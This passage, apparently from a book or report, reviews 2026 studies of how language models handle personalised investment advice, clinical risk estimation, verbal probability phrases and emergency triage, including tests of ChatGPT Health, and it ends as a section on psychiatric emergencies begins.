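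In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether models make this mistake. They invented 1,000 clients and varied their characteristics independently, so that older clients, for example, didn't tend to have higher incomes. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then built each client a portfolio from the same 20 investment products. The researchers trained a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

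In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. The models gave stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. Age and investment horizon usually mattered far less than risk tolerance, and income mattered very little. Only the full-size GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

To summarise how the weight is spread across details, Ross and Lo square each detail's share and add up the results. If five details count equally, the score is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one has 80% of the weight and the other four have 5% each, the score is 0.8² + (4 × 0.05²) = 0.65. GPT-4o's stock allocations scored 0.78.

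Requiring the models to search the web first didn't solve the problem. It made GPT-4o's cash decisions depend on more of the client's details, but its stock decisions became slightly more concentrated. All four models spread the money across more types of investment, but the GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

There is no agreed correct portfolio for any of these clients, so the study can't show how many got unsuitable advice. A good adviser might also give risk tolerance the most weight, but a rule that barely considers the other details seems unlikely to protect Eric.

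A later audit shows the same pattern in newer models, though they take some account of age. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) paired the details of 100 American households with each risk rating from 0 to 10 and gave them to seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. At a rating of 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households.

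### The same client, asked twice

Relying so heavily on one answer is a bigger problem if the answer is unreliable. In 2007 and 2009, a US government survey asked the same households how much financial risk they were willing to take, and offered four answers to choose from. In 3,712 households the same person responded both times, and 41% of these people chose a different answer the second time.

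For their main audit, Bakshi and colleagues twice gave the seven models the details of 800 households from this survey, changing only the risk answer from the person's 2007 choice to their 2009 one. The table shows the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points, for four of the models.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
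| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The last column shows that random variation in the models explains very little of the movement. Some people may have changed their minds after the 2008 financial crisis, but the advice moved by a similar 11 to 18 points when it was based on a smaller set of answers, given six months apart with no crisis in between.

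Advice should respond somewhat if a client's answer changes. To estimate how much, the researchers treated each answer as a mixture of a true attitude and random error. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth explained 21% of the variation in answers. A standard formula then gives the share of a change that an adviser should believe:

(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

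A one-step change in the answer should therefore move the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a step. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. These multiples depend on several assumptions, including how reliable the question is, but the movement in the table does not. If the reliability were 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, the excess would mostly disappear for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the multiple would fall to between 1.3 and 1.5 for the other models.

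Warning the models that the answer was unreliable reduced the movement for most of them. But it also raised the average stock allocation they recommended to clients who had refused to take any risk, from 4% to 22%. If a client meant the answer, this advice overrides a clear instruction.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, changing the client's previous answer by one step moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the movement fell to 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the advice still responded fully. Real clients will be less clear than a script, but asking them takes little effort.

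### Are human advisers better?

Human advisers, like models, will give unstable advice if they base a portfolio closely on one answer to an unreliable questionnaire, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't run their test on human advisers, but they cite a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and colleagues, which found that a model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advice did. So human advice is probably steadier when a client's answer changes by accident.

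But it may be steadier partly because it is less personal. Bakshi and colleagues also cite evidence that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Such an adviser would give consistent advice to the same client twice, but could still recommend unsuitable portfolios to both Dora and Eric.

Many people also have no adviser, so their alternative to a model's advice is their own judgement. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite surveys in which around half of adults in the US and the UK reported using language models for financial guidance. They asked 1,000 Americans to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing, sent these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen if people followed the answers throughout their lives.

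For most people, the advice was closer to standard economic theory than their actual behavior was. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They mostly held diversified funds instead of individual stocks or cryptocurrency, and the share of their portfolios in stocks fell with age after 45. Results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

This is good evidence that a model can improve on having no adviser, but it doesn't compare the model with a competent human adviser, and real people don't follow advice perfectly. The model also relied on simple rules, such as round-number savings targets, and advised people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. A more detailed request that set out the person's finances and asked for lifelong planning reduced this problem.

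The model also recommended more stocks to men than to women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared even when requests were identical except for the person's stated sex. An adviser can remove that part by leaving the client's sex out of the prompt, and may reduce the larger part by asking every client the same questions instead of pasting in whatever they wrote.

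## Can a model estimate a patient's risk and put it into words?

When a hospital patient asks how likely a serious complication is, her doctor has to estimate the chance from her record, perhaps revise it after a test, and then describe it in words she will understand as the doctor meant them. A language model can help with each step, but it can also introduce an error at each one.

### From the record to a number

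Older models were poor at estimating risk. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the models' written estimates ranked patients no better than chance and were sometimes far too high. About 11% of the patients had heart failure, but the larger of the two models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77 for that condition, meaning its estimates were on average 77 percentage points away from the observed frequency. A conventional classifier trained on the same records had an ECE of 0.10.

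When the researchers added each patient's sex to the description, the larger model's ECE fell to 0.01. The model may have started giving nearly everyone a number close to the base rate, as the imaginary forecaster Ann did. It probably hadn't learned to recognise heart failure.

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, found a different problem in newer open models, which gave most patients one of a few risk estimates. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients and asked for each patient's chance of dying in hospital, without letting the model reason first. A single number made up 37% of its estimates, and seven numbers made up 75.3%. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, seven numbers made up 86.5%.

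A model that reuses a few round figures ranks patients less well because those with the same estimate are tied. If a doctor has one free monitoring bed and a dozen patients at "15%", the estimates don't help the doctor choose between them. Reusing round figures also limits calibration, because a model that gives no estimates between 5% and 15% can't give an accurate estimate for a group in which 9% die.

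The internal probabilities of gpt-oss-120b were much more varied, with 1,375 distinct values. But when the model reasoned before answering, it gave its chosen answer, death or survival, a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 72% of cases the reasoning had already ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, so the final answer only repeated it.

The reasoning was also often one-sided. For one patient, the model wrote one explanation that mentioned only signs of decline and predicted death, and another that mentioned only signs of recovery and predicted survival. Jang and colleagues tried telling the model to weigh the evidence for both outcomes before deciding. They then used the share of ten answers that predicted death as the risk estimate. The instruction reduced the ECE from 0.236 to 0.205, a small gain, but a doctor only has to add one sentence to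 the prompt.

GPT-5.1, a stronger model that wrote its estimates as numbers, did quite well at predicting deaths in one set of intensive-care records. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a specialised model. It did much worse at predicting which patients would develop sepsis within six hours (0.72 compared with 0.90). Only about 4% of patients did, so always answering 4% would have earned a Brier score of:

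0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038

GPT-5.1 scored 0.084, which is worse than using the base rate alone.

Training can fix much of this. Jang and colleagues trained a small open model to write the case for each outcome separately, then go straight to its answer without stating a verdict in between. The model's average expected calibration error (ECE) across five sets of records was 0.038, and it ranked patients about as well as the best specialised models. A doctor using a general chatbot doesn't get the benefit of that training.

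### Against two specialists

Some patients who survive a burst blood vessel on the surface of the brain later lose blood flow to part of the brain, usually between days 3 and 14. Doctors find this complication hard to predict. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, asked GPT-5.5 Thinking and two experienced intensive-care specialists to predict it from the records of patients at a Turkish hospital. The main analysis covered 201 patients, of whom 60 had the complication. The model and the specialists made separate predictions from the data available on days 1, 3 and 5.

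The model ranked patients about as well as the specialists did, with an AUROC between 0.703 and 0.747 compared with their 0.712 to 0.764. The researchers had decided in advance to count the model as no worse if its AUROC was clearly within 0.10 of each specialist's. This margin is generous because the specialists' AUROCs were only about 0.24 above chance.

The comparison also slightly favoured the model, which could give any whole percentage, while the specialists chose from four broad ranges and so produced many ties. Sorting the model's estimates into the same four ranges made its ranking of patients worse. Its AUROC on the first day fell from 0.703 to 0.666, and the researchers could no longer show that it was within the margin.

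The model erred more on the side of caution than the specialists did. It rated as low-risk between 3% and 12% of the patients who developed the complication, compared with 12% to 15% for one specialist and 17% to 23% for the other. But it also rated as low-risk only 30.5% of the patients who stayed well, compared with about 53% for the specialists. It was less likely to rate patients in either group low-risk, but no better at telling the two groups apart. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with unnecessary scans and monitoring.

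The researchers also asked the model how confident it was in each estimate. Its average confidence was about 74% when its prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that older models similarly stated more than 80% confidence in their exam answers whether or not they were right. A doctor should probably ignore the stated confidence. It isn't clear what it should mean, since the estimated risk already expresses how unsure the model is about the outcome.

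The risk estimates were fairly stable, changing by about four percentage points on average when the researchers repeated the question. However, the study left out patients who died before the fifth day, so it provides little evidence about the sickest patients. A simple score based on swelling in the first brain scan had an AUROC of 0.716, not significantly different from the model's at any stage.

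### All 384 patients

Doctors often use risk scores because they are quick and give the same answer every time. The revised Geneva score estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, before any scan. The doctor adds up points for each risk factor, symptom and sign the patient has.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 3 |
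| Surgery or a broken leg within the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain when pressing on a deep leg vein, with swelling in that leg | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high. A 72-year-old (1 point) with a heart rate of 104 (5), pain in one leg (3) and a previous clot (3) gets 12 points, which is high risk.

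Seven of the findings are either present or absent and heart rate has three levels, so there are 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible patients. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, described all of them to Claude Opus 4.8 without naming the score and asked whether the risk was low, intermediate or high. In a separate test, they listed the findings and asked how many points each should get. The model gave the published points all 20 times.

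It was much worse at classifying the patients, and the wording of the prompt made a large difference. The two versions of the prompt contained the same information. One stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and added one line saying that anything unlisted was absent.

| | Absent findings listed | Absent findings left out |
|---|---|---|
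| Model's category matched the score's | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients whom the model called low-risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Model's stated total matched the score's | 52.8% | 91.8% |
| Model's category changed when asked again | 26.6% | 22.9% |

The third row covers only the minority of answers in which the model mentioned a Geneva score, didn't mention a rival rule and wrote out a total, but it suggests that part of the problem was simple addition. The model usually chose the right rule and recalled its point values, but often got the wrong sum when the prompt also listed what the patient didn't have.

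Heston and Hwang think the explicit negatives were the most likely cause, though that prompt was also longer and they didn't test the two effects separately. The model also tended to give a lower category to patients with more absent findings, even when their scores were the same. This is awkward for doctors, because good medical notes record important negatives such as "no previous clots".

The percentages don't show how often the model would misclassify real patients, because half of the 384 imaginary patients have cancer and half are coughing up blood, far higher proportions than a clinic would normally see. If a validated score exists, the safest course is for the doctor to add it up directly or use an ordinary calculator.

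Choosing the right calculator takes judgement too. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, gave nine models and two people multiple-choice questions about which medical calculator suited a case. On the 100 questions that both the models and the people answered, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 66% right and the people averaged 79.5%. That model is now old, and the margins of error overlapped slightly.

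### Is it wrong to disagree with a score?

Disagreeing with the Geneva score is not always a mistake. The score uses only eight facts, and a doctor who knows something else about the patient may have good reason to depart from it. Even with the same facts, people can disagree about what counts as "low risk", and Heston and Hwang didn't give the model a cutoff. A model that matched the score less often could, in principle, be more accurate. Heston and Hwang couldn't test this because their patients were imaginary, so there was no data on whether any of them had a clot.

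However, some of the model's answers were wrong by any standard. In 2% to 3% of the relevant comparisons, it put a patient in a lower risk category than an otherwise identical patient with fewer risk factors, which is an error if every factor adds to the risk. It is also an error to change the category when the same facts appear in a different form, whichever category is right. A hospital can check a model for both errors without waiting to see which patients fall ill.

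Doctors disagree with reference standards as well. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, a May 2026 study, asked eight clinicians and 11 models to sort 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference and 0 means no more than chance, individual clinicians scored from 0.15 to 0.93. Five of the models equalled or beat the clinicians' pooled score of 0.52. But an average agreement score can hide the errors that would matter most to a patient. Several models confused the lowest risk class with the highest, which no clinician did.

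### Before and after a test

A doctor who has estimated a patient's risk may then order a test. The likelihood ratio measures how much the result should change the estimate. For a positive result, it is the chance that an ill person tests positive divided by the chance that a healthy person does. For the screening test worked through earlier, these were 90% and 9%:

Likelihood ratio of a positive result = 0.90 ÷ 0.09 = 10

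Likelihood ratio of a negative result = 0.10 ÷ 0.91 = 0.11

The doctor converts the first estimate to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts back. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 2.5, which is a 71% chance. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes Fagan's nomogram, a chart many doctors use to skip the arithmetic. They draw a straight line from the first estimate through the likelihood ratio to the answer.

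The calculation is easy, but any error in the first estimate carries through it. Suppose the true chance before the test is 20% and a model says 40%:

| Estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 3% |
| 40% | 87% | 7% |

A doctor who stops investigating below 5% would send the patient home after a negative result in the first case and order more tests in the second.

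A few studies have compared models with clinicians on this task. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Adam Rodman and colleagues based on five short written cases. After a negative test result, GPT-4's estimates were closer to the right answer than clinicians' in all five cases, but the results were mixed after a positive one. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It was better than GPT-4 at listing possible diagnoses and planning care, but not at estimating probabilities.

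When the journal Science published that study in 2026, its title no longer included "superhuman". According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, the researchers called for trials with real patients before hospitals rely on such systems. Both models are now old, and five written cases are too few to show how well a current model would revise a real patient's risk.

### What "likely" means

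Once the doctor has an estimate of the risk, someone has to explain it to the patient. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked several models what probability they attached to 17 words and phrases, and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. The models agreed with people on "almost certain" and "about even" but differed on most of the other phrases. GPT-4's typical figure differed from people's by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely".

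Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, summarises the published version of the study. Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when the reader takes it to mean about 65%. Kejriwal also writes that changing "he" to "she" in the prompt often made the models' estimates more rigid, and that this reflected bias in their training data. The 2024 preprint supports a weaker claim. The GPT models' answers varied less than people's whichever pronoun the prompt used, and swapping the pronouns almost never made a significant difference.

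The effect of language was clearer, at least for some phrases. Asking in Chinese instead of English moved both GPT models' figures for "highly likely" by 10 points. For "we doubt", it moved GPT-4's figure by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65. Translation may explain part of this, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". A doctor who uses a model to translate advice for a patient should check the words that describe risk especially carefully.

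These were old models, and newer ones seem closer to people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people do and mostly gave similar probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people put at 37%. People also disagree widely with each other about that word. Some take it to mean almost no chance and others a roughly even chance, so doctors should probably avoid it.

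In most of the remaining differences, the models attached higher probabilities to the words than people do. If a model writes that a side effect is "unlikely", the patient may therefore imagine a smaller risk than the model's own figure and feel falsely reassured, and may be too pessimistic if it writes that recovery is "unlikely". The gap looked slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for this was weak. The figures for people came from studies that are decades old, so some of the gap may reflect changes in how people use the words.

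Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words for probability consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. If one small model summarises a patient's risks in words and another reads the summary, much of the original information could be lost.

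Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model interprets a word such as "unlikely" as a higher probability when it is attached to a claim the model rates as true. People do this too, but much less. So if a consultant's letter calls a diagnosis "unlikely" and the model rates it as correct, the model's summary could overstate the probability the consultant meant.

### Turning a prediction into a sentence

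A hospital might have a statistical model calculate a patient's risk and ask a language model only to explain it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine language models in that role. Each prompt contained 100 simulated estimates of the same risk, such as 8%, 6% and 12%. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The topics included cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations.

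Whether a model can estimate a patient's risk and whether it can put that risk into words are separate questions. "The risk is about 10%, and we are fairly sure of that" means something different to a patient than "our best guess is 10%, but it could easily be 30%".

GPT-5.4 was very good at the first question. It always chose the same phrase for the same estimates, and its choices rose steadily with the risk. They were also close to the phrases' expert-agreed meanings, with an average error of about eight percentage points. Most of the other models were wrong by 24 to 41 points, and all nine tended to make events sound more likely than they were. Most of the models tested were small and open, so the results are better evidence about what a hospital might run on its own computers than about the leading chatbots.

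All nine models did badly on the second question. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the words followed the numbers more closely, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were. They did no better when the prompt stated the most likely risk and the amount of evidence behind it, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

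The test was probably too harsh on this point, though. It penalised models for leaving phrases unused, but even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so none of them warranted the phrase "completely uncertain". When the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood. A doctor should therefore write the sentence about certainty personally or check it closely.

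### Putting a number beside the word

The obvious remedy is to give the patient both the word and the number. Good evidence from outside medicine supports this. The UN's climate panel assigns a range to each of its probability phrases, so that "unlikely" means a chance of at most 33%. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers' interpretations came closer to the intended ranges when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence instead of in a separate key.

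A patient needs a more specific number than that. On the panel's scale, a 12% risk of a serious side effect and a 30% risk are both "unlikely", but many patients would accept the first and refuse the second. Patients also need words, because people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread them, as the contraceptive pill warning showed. A sentence such as "This side effect is unlikely, affecting about 12 in every 100 people who take the drug" gives the patient the word, the count and the group it refers to.

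None of the studies of models' wording tested whether patients understand such a sentence better or make better decisions after reading it. Patients would at least not have to guess what the model meant by "unlikely". But the sentence would also make a bad estimate look precise, so the 12 should come from a trial or a validated score that the doctor has checked.

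## Do chatbots recognise a medical or psychiatric emergency?

Many people now consult a chatbot before they contact a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' medical advice, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. They were asking for triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more. Under-triage can be fatal, while over-triage mostly wastes time, money and space in emergency departments.

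### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues from a New York hospital system began testing it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of 30 medical scenarios, making 60 vignettes, or short written cases. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

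Three doctors decided how urgent each case was, using four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half the vignettes were clear cases with one right answer. The rest were edge cases, for which the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The researchers then ran 16 variations of every vignette, for a total of 960 responses. They varied whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient was Black or white, whether the message included a misleading comment, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters using only the information in the message, without asking questions first.

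Here are the results for the clear cases.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Most of the over-triage at the lowest level came from messages without test results. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of those, compared with 34% of messages with results. For example, it usually told a 24-year-old with a mild sore throat to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which seems cautious but not unreasonable. Once the researchers added a negative test for a bacterial infection, it recommended staying at home. It never told a patient who could have stayed at home to go to an emergency department.

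The under-triage is more worrying. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. But those 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two patients. One had a worsening asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. He had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and in one version his test results suggested his breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

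The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the other emergencies would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192), so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

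A referee similarly wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that ChatGPT Health seemed better at emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The referee added that the 960 responses are a weaker stress test than they appear, because most of the variations barely affected the advice.

### When a friend says it's nothing serious

Only the misleading comments had a statistically significant effect, and only in the edge cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another. The recommendation shifted from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with a misleading comment, compared with 8 of 240 without one.

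Odds without a comment = 8 ÷ 232 = 0.034

Odds with a comment = 32 ÷ 208 = 0.154

Odds ratio = 0.154 ÷ 0.034 = 4.5

The published odds ratio of 11.7 is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same case. Some cases shift easily and others hardly ever do, so pooling them makes the effect look smaller than it is within a single case. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% without, so a shift was four times as likely with a comment, although the odds ratio can be misread as meaning almost 12 times.

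According to the paper's summary, this happened when family or friends played the symptoms down. But some of the comments were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. So an irrelevant remark can change the advice in a borderline case, but these results are weak evidence that reassurance from a friend makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

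The clear cases don't support that conclusion either. Among those that needed care immediately or within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13.4% of those with a misleading comment and 17.9% of those without one, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. This difference could be due to chance.

The patient's race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect. But the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients, so the test can't rule out a serious bias.

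### Suicide-crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios in which the patient had suicidal thoughts. They ran each scenario with and without test results, in all 16 variations, which produced 224 responses. The banner appeared in only 41 responses and never appeared in four of the seven scenarios.

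One patient was a 27-year-old who had thought of a specific method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide.

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, says the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably in lower-risk scenarios. The evidence for this is thin. The banner appeared in 17% of responses (16 of 96) to patients who had thought of a method, and in 24% (23 of 96) to patients whom the researchers classed as having active thoughts but no method. However, all 23 came from one scenario. The banner appeared in only 6% of responses (2 of 32) to the one remaining patient,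 whose suicidal thoughts were passive and who should have been at the lowest risk.

The data show that the banner was unreliable, which is serious, but a missing banner didn't always mean bad advice. Every response to the 27-year-old recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, one of the two levels of urgency the doctors had accepted.

### The same cases with other models

According to the trade publication DHInsights, OpenAI said the test did not reflect how ChatGPT Health is meant to work, because users normally give more context by answering follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a tool that underestimates the urgency of clearly written cases is unlikely to do better when real patients give incomplete or contradictory descriptions.

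In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the exam-style format had affected the results. ChatGPT Health wasn't available where they worked, so they tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

They first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, and the models did 6.4 percentage points better with ordinary patient-style messages than with the exam-style format. For the asthma scenario, they also ran a test that changed only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent the patient to the emergency department in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

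The second experiment used the original 60 vignettes in their basic variation, with no misleading comment or obstacle. Six models received each vignette both as the exact original prompt and in a version with the same facts, worded more like a patient's message. They answered the reworded version either by choosing a letter or in their own words. In most formats, each model answered each vignette twice. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted the free answers to the four levels.

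The table shows how often each of the four emergency vignettes led to a recommendation to go to the emergency department. Where there are two numbers, the two models that converted the answers disagreed. ChatGPT Health's figures cover all 16 variations, except in the last row, where they cover only the basic one.

| | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, letter | Six models, patient's wording, free text |
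|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 52% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | 80.0% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 78.7% |

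Free text therefore helped three models in the first experiment but slightly reduced accuracy in the second. The researchers also removed the answer instructions from the original prompt, otherwise keeping its wording. This barely changed accuracy across all 60 vignettes (80.6%) but raised under-triage of the emergencies from 17% to 35%.

The free-text answers explain much of this. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. For the asthma patient without test results, the advice was to be seen within hours. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so these answers counted as under-triage. The patient couldn't reply as they could in a real conversation, yet the advice in 60% of all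 free-text answers depended on something the patient would have to check or report, and 37% included at least one question.

Doctors also disagreed about the right answers. A clinician on Fraile Navarro's team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in the cases ChatGPT Health under-triaged. Their position seems stronger for the version of the asthma case with test results, which showed early signs of respiratory failure, than for the version without them.

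The replication shows that the 52% figure is not a good estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. But the letter format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt and the asthma patient's test results, the other models chose the emergency department 12 times out of 12, while ChatGPT Health did so 3 times out of 16. Perhaps ChatGPT Health did worse because it was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model.

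Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that their 17% should be compared with 25%, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in the basic variation. The 25% figure probably understates how often ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies, because only one of its 16 responses to the asthma patient without test results was correct, and that one happened to be its response to the basic variation.

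Other models can fail on these prompts too. In a separate check of the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies without test results, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variations of each. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in only 7 of the 16 for asthma and 9 of the 16 for ketoacidosis.

OpenEvidence, a tool designed for doctors that looks up sources before it answers, did better than ChatGPT Health. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same vignettes in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, all of them without test results.

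### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their own test on psychiatric cases, where urgency is harder to measure because there is often no equivalent of a blood test. They used 112 vignettes, split equally among four levels of urgency, covering conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. A model rewrote each vignette as a long message from the patient or someone close to them, with all the facts needed for a decision. Fifteen chatbots, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026, then chose an urgency level for each message.

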